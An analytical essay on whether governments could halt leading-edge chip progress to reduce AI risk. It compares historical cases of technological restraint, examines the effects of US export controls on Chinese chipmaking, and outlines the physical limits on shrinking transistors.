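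Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons. For chips, that number matters more than the number that decided against them, because improvement stops only if every leading producer stops. If thirty countries consider building a leading-edge fab and most decide against it, Moore's Law continues at TSMC.

The nuclear powers stopped exploding new weapon designs, one after another, in the 1990s, though they kept their existing arsenals. In the following two decades, only North Korea tested a weapon. The halt in testing may be the nearest precedent for a research ban among rivals, but foreign seismometers could detect most violations, and they could not detect an experiment inside a chip fab. The American weapons laboratories replaced the tests with simulations and paid for some of the fastest computers in the world to run them.

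Regulation held back nuclear power mostly by raising its cost. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarises case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. At first, the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of total nuclear capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. Economists also blame high interest rates, poor project management and designs that changed during construction, so regulation probably does not explain the whole tenfold increase.

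Some countries went further. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its own and finished in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries have forgone $1 billion to $10 billion a year in value, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Their utilities could burn coal or gas instead, so people still had electricity. The lesson for chips is that a government can change how a technology's costs move over time without banning anything, if it makes each new plant slow and expensive enough to build.

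### Research that scientists held back

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether bacteria altered this way could spread disease. Researchers complied until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk, which prohibited only the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them, as the research revealed no harm. By 1982 regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria.

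Asilomar was an example of restraint, as Grace says, but the full pause lasted about seven months and a profitable industry followed. Historians have also questioned the story that the scientists selflessly put safety first. The organisers hoped to keep legislators from stepping in, and they left biological weapons off the agenda.

Giving up geoengineering looks like a much larger sacrifice. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet, and AI Impacts estimates that the benefits would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of a thousandth as much. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned a test flight in northern Sweden for 2021 that would have released no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, published a letter against it,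 and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison thinks the letter was probably the main reason. The role of opposition in stopping an earlier British experiment, SPICE, is less clear, because its organisers also had a conflict of interest over a patent.

Opponents of these experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. A ban on chip research would similarly prevent engineers from showing what a new process would have been worth, so the losses from the ban would be hard to see.

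Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are rare mainly because review boards distrust them. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. That estimate is debatable, since preparing a safe dose of the virus also takes months. The explanation about review boards is more convincing, because a board that approves a trial gets the blame if a volunteer dies and little credit if the vaccine arrives early. An agency that licensed chip research to prevent an AI catastrophe would have the same incentive to refuse.

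AI Impacts itself acknowledges the biggest weakness in these cases, which is that society would have gained a great deal but it is unclear who could have made money. For example, no company can charge everyone who benefits from cooler weather, whereas TSMC and Nvidia are paid for their chips every quarter.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, are the clearest example of a profitable product that the whole world gave up. Several countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to a worldwide phase-out. A few chemical companies made most of the supply, and they could also sell the replacements. The gases had little military importance, and satellite images of the ozone hole made the damage easy to understand. When some factories in China broke the ban in the 2010s, scientists detected the emissions in air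 samples.

### The Soviet campaign against cybernetics

Computing has also faced political attack. In January 1950 *Time* magazine put a computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill, and in May the editor Boris Agapov responded by mocking the capitalist dream of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient machines, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). The campaign soon targeted cybernetics, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's theory that animals, machines and societies regulate themselves through feedback. Soviet philosophers and psychologists called it a reactionary pseudo-science that served imperialism.

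But in the same month as the *Time* cover, the Soviet government issued a secret decree ordering two large digital computers, and at Stalin's request it named the people responsible for each. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, shows that the campaign did not target the machines. The critics praised the computer as a technical achievement and approved of using it for calculation and automation, but objected to comparing it with a brain or using it as a model of life or society. Computer builders did not dispute the philosophy and presented their own work as mere "machine mathematics". Some engineers even denounced Wiener in print while using his ideas, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*.

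Construction sped up during the campaign. A team of 27 in Kiev finished the MESM, the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe, in December 1951. The Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow had 60 people in 1948, and by April 1952 just one of its laboratories had almost 150. The two large machines from the decree, the STRELA and the BESM, went into service in 1953 and 1955 and were used largely for nuclear weapons, missiles and other military problems.

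The campaign did narrow what people used computers for. Gerovitch finds that specialists kept to mathematical physics and gave up modelling in biology and sociology. Military programmes took most of the computer time anyway, so it is hard to say how much civilian work the ideology alone prevented. The attacks faded after Stalin died in 1953, and by 1961 the Communist Party was promoting cybernetics as a tool for building communism. Soviet computing later fell far behind, but rivalry between ministries and a lack of common standards seem to explain that better than the articles of 1950.

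In 1948 the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko gave a speech, personally edited by Stalin, condemning modern genetics as a Western error, and his followers took control of the field. Physicists escaped a similar purge in 1949, reportedly by pointing out that the atomic bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. Historians disagree about whether military need or the physicists' skill at Stalinist politics saved them. Either way, the dictatorship could suppress a science, but it chose to fund more research where the science was useful for weapons.

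### American restrictions on cryptography

The United States has spent half a century trying to hold back cryptography, a branch of computing that it also depends on. Governments did most serious research on codes in secret until the 1970s, when academics published methods of their own. In 1976 they showed how two strangers can agree on a secret key over a public network, and the RSA system of 1977 made it practical to encrypt a message with a key that everyone knows.

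In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might break the arms export rules. The government also put secrecy orders on two inventions in 1978, then withdrew both after a public outcry. Researchers later agreed to send papers to the NSA for voluntary review, and the reviews hindered few papers.

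Officials had more success with products. The government's Data Encryption Standard of 1977 used a key of only 56 bits, short enough that a powerful agency could eventually try every possibility. As Zaaiman (2026) observes in *When silicon got serious about security*, faster hardware made the standard insecure, and a purpose-built machine broke it by brute force in 1998. If the price of computing halves every two years, trying every key becomes more than a thousand times cheaper over those 21 years. Washington also regulated exports of strong encryption as weapons, so American companies usually sold a weakened version abroad.

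In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and eased the export limits, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining ones. Zaaiman credits the courts, which treated code as protected speech. They were part of the reason, but the leading appeal ruling never became final, and software companies were also complaining loudly about sales lost to foreign rivals. The restrictions had slowed the spread of strong encryption for years without stopping it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak versions made for export under those restrictions, which attackers could exploit.

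The dispute returned in 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The New York Times reported in early December that the request came from the NSA, which wanted to limit any further research to a small team working with the agency. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

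In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the weaknesses they found, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They also argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

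In the 1970s the NSA struggled to restrict cryptography research because any mathematician could do it. In 2026 the government had only a few AI companies to persuade, and it seems to have got at least partial cooperation without a new law. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, much of it out of public view. Chipmakers are just as few, so governments could put similar quiet pressure on them. But chipmakers could make the same reply as the AI companies, and they could point to actual Chinese competitors.

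### Where chips fall

The table compares the cases on four features that seem to have mattered. The ratings are rough.

| Case | Producers | Military value | Visible harm | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa firearms | Licensed smiths | Low in peacetime | Memory of civil war | Swords, bows | Improvement stalled |
| Ming voyages | One court | Low | High cost | Private trade | Ended |
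| Nuclear weapons | A few states | Very high | Hiroshima, fallout | Protection by an ally | Spread slowed, testing nearly ended |
| Nuclear power | Few builders, many utilities | Some | Accidents | Coal, gas | Costs rose, some bans |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Possible | None | Safer experiments | Paused for months |
| Geoengineering | A few research teams | Low | None yet | Cutting emissions | Field tests rare |
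| Challenge trials | Drug companies | Low | Past abuses | Ordinary trials | Rare |
| CFCs | A few companies | Low | Ozone hole | New gases | Phased out |
| Soviet computers | A few state institutes | Very high | None | Slower calculation | Building sped up |
| Cryptography | Anyone with a computer | High | Little | Foreign products | Limits mostly failed |
| Leading-edge chips | A few companies | Very high | Little so far | Older chips | Undecided |

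Chips look as easy to restrain as CFCs if we consider only the number of producers, but their military value suggests they would be harder to restrain. In the three older cases where military value was high or very high, no leading power gave the technology up. Leading powers limited testing or tried to keep the technology from others, and the United States is now trying to do the latter with its chip export controls.

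Chips do little visible harm themselves, so if AI caused a disaster, the public might blame the company that trained the model and not the factory that made the chips. But public anger can spread further than experts expect. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a good argument for building better reactors, but that much of the public took it as a reason not to have reactors at all.

Older chips would be a tolerable substitute for most consumers, but not for a general who suspects that the other side has something better. According to Verfassungsblog, restraint was also more likely in the past when a technology took a long time to develop, with uncertain rewards and nothing to sell along the way. Chipmaking is nearly the opposite, since sales from each generation help pay for the next.

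### Selective histories and the case for inevitability

Each side can accuse the other of choosing only the cases that suit it. Verfassungsblog argues that restraint looks rarer than it was because people remember the weapons states built far better than the ones they abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

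People who look for examples of restraint also find technologies that were dropped or delayed for other reasons. Verfassungsblog's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dangerous but also very expensive, and the flying shuttle, which weavers could have had thousands of years earlier if anyone had thought of it. Grace notes that nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Fleming noticed what the mould did. Such delays are good evidence that useful ideas can go unused for years, but not much evidence about whether a government could stop an industry that already earns hundreds of billions of dollars. The research is also limited, since Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and chose ones with protest movements, and AI Impacts has investigated three cases and only listed many others.

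A fairer test would start from a complete list of cases and count how many ended in restraint. The record of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest to such a list, and in it all but a few countries held back. None of the collections includes a technology with both a large commercial market and great military value that all the leading powers agreed to stop improving. Hardly anyone has attempted such an agreement, though, so the lack of an example is weaker evidence than it seems.

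Others have argued for inevitability more carefully than Suleyman. Harrison cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will eventually develop all important basic capabilities if scientific progress does not stop. A research ban is meant to stop that progress, at least for chips, so the conjecture does not count against a ban. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument, that military and economic competition works like natural selection, is harder to answer. Dafoe argues that rivals that adopt a powerful technology will outgrow or defeat a society that declines it, so that over time only adopters are left, and Japan after 1853 fits this well.

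Even so, Dafoe allows that people have a good deal of freedom in the short run, which can last for centuries. By Suleyman's account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Suleyman counts this as a failure of containment, but Berglas would have considered so long a delay a success, since he hoped a ban on faster chips might gain a few decades. The Ottomans could do without printing for that long because their rivals did not overwhelm them, however, and a country that stopped improving its chips while others continued would probably notice the difference within a few years.

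## What have export controls done to chipmaking in China?

The American-led effort to keep advanced chip technology out of China is the closest thing to a real-world test of political suppression. Chinese fabs have never had the best lithography machines, and this has limited their density, yield and output. But the test is imperfect because the controls target one country, whose government is working hard to advance its chipmaking. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, each government would restrain its own chipmakers. TSMC and Nvidia have also kept improving throughout, so if the controls have slowed Moore's Law at all, they have done so only in China.

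### The Cold War embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. It lasted 45 years without a treaty. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, says that the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members that tried to control what happened to goods after the first sale. Smuggling was common. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools, which officials had recorded as older models and spare parts. Soviet submarines became quieter as a result.

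The Soviet bloc fell far behind in computing anyway. In *Soviet Computer Technology*, the CIA expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one, and judged Soviet magnetic disks to be about a decade behind. A 1983 estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology generally about five years behind the West, but up to 15 years in some vital areas of computing.

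It is hard to say how much of this CoCom caused. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign computers instead of its own struggling designs. Cappiello concludes in *Minding the Gap* that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. China is better placed than the Soviet Union was because it sells electronics worldwide, can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and has recruited engineers from ASML and TSMC.

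### What the rules block

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the fastest AI processors to China. That rule leaves Chinese companies with less computing power. But it doesn't hinder Chinese fabs, and it may help them by removing their strongest competitor.

The equipment controls do hinder fabs. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has barred ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. Chinese fabs therefore use the previous generation, which prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed to restrict some of these too. The Dutch first restricted the top models and widened the rules in September 2024, but a capable older model, ASML's NXT:1980i,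 was still reaching China in late 2026.

Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch the pattern into them and measure the result. American and Japanese companies make many of the best of these machines, and both countries restrict exports of the ones suited to advanced chips. A fab with poorer measuring tools takes longer to find out why its chips fail.

In December 2024 the United States restricted the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI processors need, along with software that adapts DUV machines for finer work. The October 2022 rules also require American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. That requirement does not apply to Dutch engineers, and members of China's EUV project have said that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

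The United States can restrict exports by the Dutch company ASML through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary.

The rules took effect in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the memory rules took effect. A research ban that governments negotiated in public for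 years would presumably set off a similar rush to stockpile.

### Small features without EUV

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 though it had no EUV machines. Its main customer for advanced chips is Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, whose Ascend processors are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

A DUV machine can print features as small as 38 nanometres, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. Lines of that width, with equal gaps, repeat every 76 nanometres, while the finest wires on a 5 nm chip repeat every 36. To print lines closer together, a fab uses multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern between several masks. With two masks, it prints every second line, etches those lines into a protective layer, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. This can halve the spacing, and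 four exposures can in principle halve it again.

The exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires will touch. Each one also requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and any of these steps can ruin a chip. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, write that a modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that with DUV the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Suppose 12 layers need four exposures instead of one, which adds 36, and each added exposure spoils 2 percent of the chips. A process that would otherwise yield 80 percent then yields

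0.80 × 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.39.

The 2 percent figure is invented, but the result is close to what people in the industry report. Hindustan Times puts the yield from this method at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80. Multi-patterning also takes more machine time. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. For SMIC's 5 nm process, which is still in development, they cite costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 percent.

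SMIC is also slower than TSMC. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, while TSMC takes about three months on similar nodes. Engineers who wait longer for results probably learn more slowly from their mistakes.

AI processors suffer most from a high defect rate because they are so large. The research group Epoch AI works through an example. If a phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields 70 percent, the same density of defects would leave an 800 square millimetre chip with

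0.70^(800/137) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percent. This probably explains a decision Huawei made for its newest processor, the Ascend 950. Its predecessor used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC, and the 950 uses two of about 400. By the same formula, the change roughly doubles the yield, from 18 to 35 percent.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) reported that SMIC's newest process, N+3, could produce a good phone chip but would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. The report was right about the low yields but too pessimistic about Huawei, which now makes the Ascend 950 on N+3 in large numbers and is evidently willing to accept yields that would ruin an ordinary chip company.

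### How far behind China is

Epoch AI compares the two supply chains using estimates for 2026. To add up different chips, it converts each company's output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a processor that first shipped in 2022.

| 2026 | Huawei and SMIC | Nvidia and TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Newest process used for AI chips | N+3 (7 nm class) | N3P (3 nm class) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 224 million |
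| Peak speed of one chip, 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ (B300) |
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. The true gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. If its Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though only about 30 percent as many operations.

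The lag in years depends on what we measure. In manufacturing, it has grown since 2022, but by less than the four years it would have grown if SMIC had made no progress. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and 5 nm chips in 2020. SMIC reached 7 nm in 2022, four years behind TSMC. By early 2026 it had N+3, a process between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm, which put it about six or seven years behind.

The lag looks shorter and steadier in finished AI chips than in manufacturing. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which puts Huawei at least four years behind. Epoch AI expects that in late 2028 Huawei's Ascend 970 will approach the speed of Nvidia's B200, which was released in late 2024. It expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The chip lag is shorter partly because Nvidia tends to adopt a new manufacturing process a few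 years after phone makers do.

Even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind Nvidia, the gap between their chips can widen if Nvidia's improve faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. If Huawei is four years behind in both cases, an advantage of 7 times implies that Nvidia's chips improve by about 63 percent a year, and 17.5 times implies that they double each year. The gap may soon narrow, however, because Huawei has moved the next chip in its series, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If the 960DT arrives on time and is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei promises, Nvidia's advantage would fall to about 9 times.

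A shortage of memory is currently the biggest limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power until 2028. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, citing tight component supply. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of these chips for one data centre, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year's production.

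SMIC's wafer capacity seems to be less of a constraint than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that a quarter of that would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. The rule on memory, the last to be introduced, may therefore be limiting Chinese output more than any other rule right now. As Chinese memory production grows, Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of each chip to become the larger problem. That weakness results from the ban on EUV.

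Huawei plans to make denser chips without EUV. Its method, called LogicFolding, stacks two layers of logic, which fits more transistors over each square millimetre of the package without making any of them smaller. The first phone chip made this way is in mass production, and Huawei says it has 53.5 percent more transistors per unit of area, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. Huawei can't keep repeating the gain from folding part of a chip into two layers, and its roadmap shows density growing by just 5 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. AI chips are larger and much hotter, so they will not use the method until 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. A research ban would probably prompt the same response, because engineers could still stack transistors if they were forbidden to shrink them.

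### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography machines. "Mass production" overstates the planned output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts it at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys roughly 130 in a typical year. The first machines are going to SMIC and other fabs for testing. Parts delays are holding back production, and many critical parts still come from Japan, which could restrict them. The design resembles a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Still, it can reportedly reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, and no Chinese company had sold an immersion machine before.

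The EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Engineers finished a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, using some components from old ASML machines. It generates EUV light but has not yet printed anything on a wafer. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV output, compared with about 600 watts for the sources ASML sells. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

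AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, estimates when Chinese EUV machines will make 5 nm chips on a commercial scale. One method matches the Chinese prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips in 2020. Adding the same number of years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method takes the 23 years from the start of the industry's EUV programme in 1997 to 2020 and adds them to the start of China's own effort in either 2015 or 2021, which gives 2038 to 2044. For immersion DUV machines good enough for commercial 7 nm production, the same methods point to the mid-2030s.

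These forecasts extrapolate from one company's history. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and a Chinese team can skip that step. China also has stolen documents, former ASML staff and much more state money. AI might speed up the software and simulation work too, which AI Futures Project treats as a large source of uncertainty. But comparing the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines seems to overstate China's progress, since those machines could print test wafers and the prototype can't. ASML could also rely on suppliers such as the optics company Zeiss, which led the world before EUV work began. Forecasts of a few experimental chips around 2030 and commercial production in the late 2030s seem compatible, since ASML needed more than a decade to get from one to the other.

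### The position in December 2026

The Trump administration had loosened the rules on finished chips by letting Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers with a 25 percent tariff, but it still barred sales of the newer Blackwell generation. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has now stopped selling the H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. In November the Commerce Department also took a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from renting large clusters of advanced chips abroad. A ban could have a large effect. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that the Chinese-designed chips in China amount to about a million H100 equivalents, and that Chinese companies can use almost another million in Southeast Asian data centres. The United States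 has more than 30 million.

On December 3, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the three was law as of December 5.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other way of detecting diversion.
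- The MATCH Act would extend the equipment controls to most immersion DUV machines and press allies to adopt the same rules.

Under the Senate version of the MATCH Act, allies would have 150 days to agree to the controls, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). After that, the Commerce Department would impose the controls on foreign companies. Earlier drafts would also have stopped ASML from servicing machines already in China. The latest text only requires permission for servicing, which is a significant concession because these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

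The Dutch government is trying to defeat the bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden support the effort, and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year. CoCom had the same trouble with allies whose companies wanted the business, although its members at least agreed on who the adversary was.

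### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls can point out that China had money, engineers and a national plan, yet after seven years without EUV it makes a few percent of the computing power that Nvidia does. In ChinaTalk's interview, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argues for stricter controls. His group calculated that China's existing lithography machines could produce about a tenth of American production through 2035 if all of them were used for AI chips and Chinese companies solved all their other problems. But China was importing about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and if that continued, it might approach parity within a decade. A DUV ban would therefore affect China's output much more in the 2030s than today.

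Critics reply that export controls are building the industry they were meant to prevent. Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. The Chinese industry association puts their share of fab purchases at 35 percent in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors, though ASML would lose money under the act.

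The behaviour of Chinese fabs is the best reason to believe the critics. The fabs avoided domestic lithography for years, and one executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch such a machine on. A company that can't buy from ASML has little choice but to spend years debugging an inferior Chinese machine, which it would otherwise have no reason to do. Chinese companies still buy foreign equipment when they are allowed to. Machines that bond stacked chips are mostly free of controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of them, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

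China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The state founded its first lithography company in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. Domestic machines have gained least in lithography, where China needs them most. They account for only 18 percent of lithography purchases, mostly for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40 percent in etching and deposition. The controls have probably sped up the switch to domestic tools, but so far that has not made up for the loss of foreign ones.

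Another objection is that better algorithms make chips less important. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that export controls will stop Chinese AI, but it doesn't show that they failed to slow Chinese chipmaking. American companies can also adopt published algorithms, and run them on many more processors. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia hardware, which suggests that chips still matter.

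Both sides may be right, because the controls could reduce Chinese output this decade and increase it in the late 2030s. The first data that would help to decide between them will come in 2027, when the stockpile of foreign memory is gone. If the controls are limiting production, output of Ascend chips with HBM should then fall to roughly what Chinese memory makers can supply. If it keeps rising, teardowns of the chips would show whether the memory was made in China or smuggled in, and only Chinese-made memory would support the critics.

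Lithography will take longer. Chinese companies have announced breakthroughs before, so another announcement would mean little. The useful numbers are how many wafers SMIC prints on Chinese machines each month, at what yield, and how many of the machines' parts still come from Japan. Commercial 7 nm production on Chinese machines well before 2033 would suggest that the controls had sped up China's progress, especially if the domestic share of restricted tools rose faster after each new control than before it, and faster than the domestic share of tools China could still buy freely. If the MATCH Act passes and Chinese output then stalls near Brown's ceiling, that would be good evidence that the controls work. For the algorithm argument, the most useful measure is the gap between the best Chinese and American models, relative to the computing power each side used to train them.

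## Which physical limits stand in the way of smaller transistors?

Physics has already ended some of the trends behind Moore's Law and is slowing others, but no known limit rules out denser chips before 2040. The gate of a leading transistor is still more than 10 nanometres (nm) long, despite the smaller figures in node names. The Belgian research centre imec, which develops future nodes with companies such as TSMC, Intel and ASML, expects density to keep rising until at least 2038, at roughly a quarter of the pace Moore described in 1975.

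### Leakage

When a transistor is off, its gate maintains an energy barrier across the channel, the strip of silicon between the source and the drain. Few electrons have enough energy to cross it. But in quantum mechanics, an electron with too little energy still has a small chance of turning up on the far side. Physicists call this tunnelling, and its probability depends exponentially on the length L of the barrier:

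T ≈ exp(−2L√(2mE) / ħ).

Here E is the barrier's height, m is the effective mass of an electron in the material, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Suppose the barrier is 0.4 electronvolts high and the effective mass is a fifth of a free electron's, which are plausible round numbers for silicon. The probability of tunnelling is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for a 10 nm barrier and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a 5 nm one, so halving the length increases tunnelling about two million times. At room temperature, roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the electrons have enough heat energy to cross over the barrier, which is the ordinary form of leakage. Tunnelling therefore overtakes ordinary leakage when the barrier shrinks to a little over 5 nm.

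That crude estimate agrees with *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, which says electrons begin to tunnel directly from source to drain when the channel is shorter than 5 nm. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) is more pessimistic and describes a sharp rise in leakage below 10 nm. A 1999 simulation study, *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*, had already modelled gates of 3 to 10 nm and found that tunnelling could dominate in part of that range.

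Electrons can also tunnel through the insulator between the gate and the channel. By the early 2000s this was a layer of silicon dioxide only a few atoms thick. Chipmakers replaced it with hafnium oxide, which can be thicker while giving the gate the same control over the channel, but some leakage remains. *Gate-Drain Leakage Enhanced by Drain-Induced Dielectric Barrier Lowering* (2026) reports that in a transistor with a 12 nm gate, more current flowed between the gate and the drain than between the source and the drain at negative gate voltages.

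When the gate is short, the drain's electric field reaches into the channel and lowers the barrier, so the gate can't shut the transistor off properly. This problem is simpler than direct tunnelling and appears well before it as transistors shrink. Engineers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In the flat transistors of the 2000s, the gate covered only the top. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The newest transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal nanosheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet.

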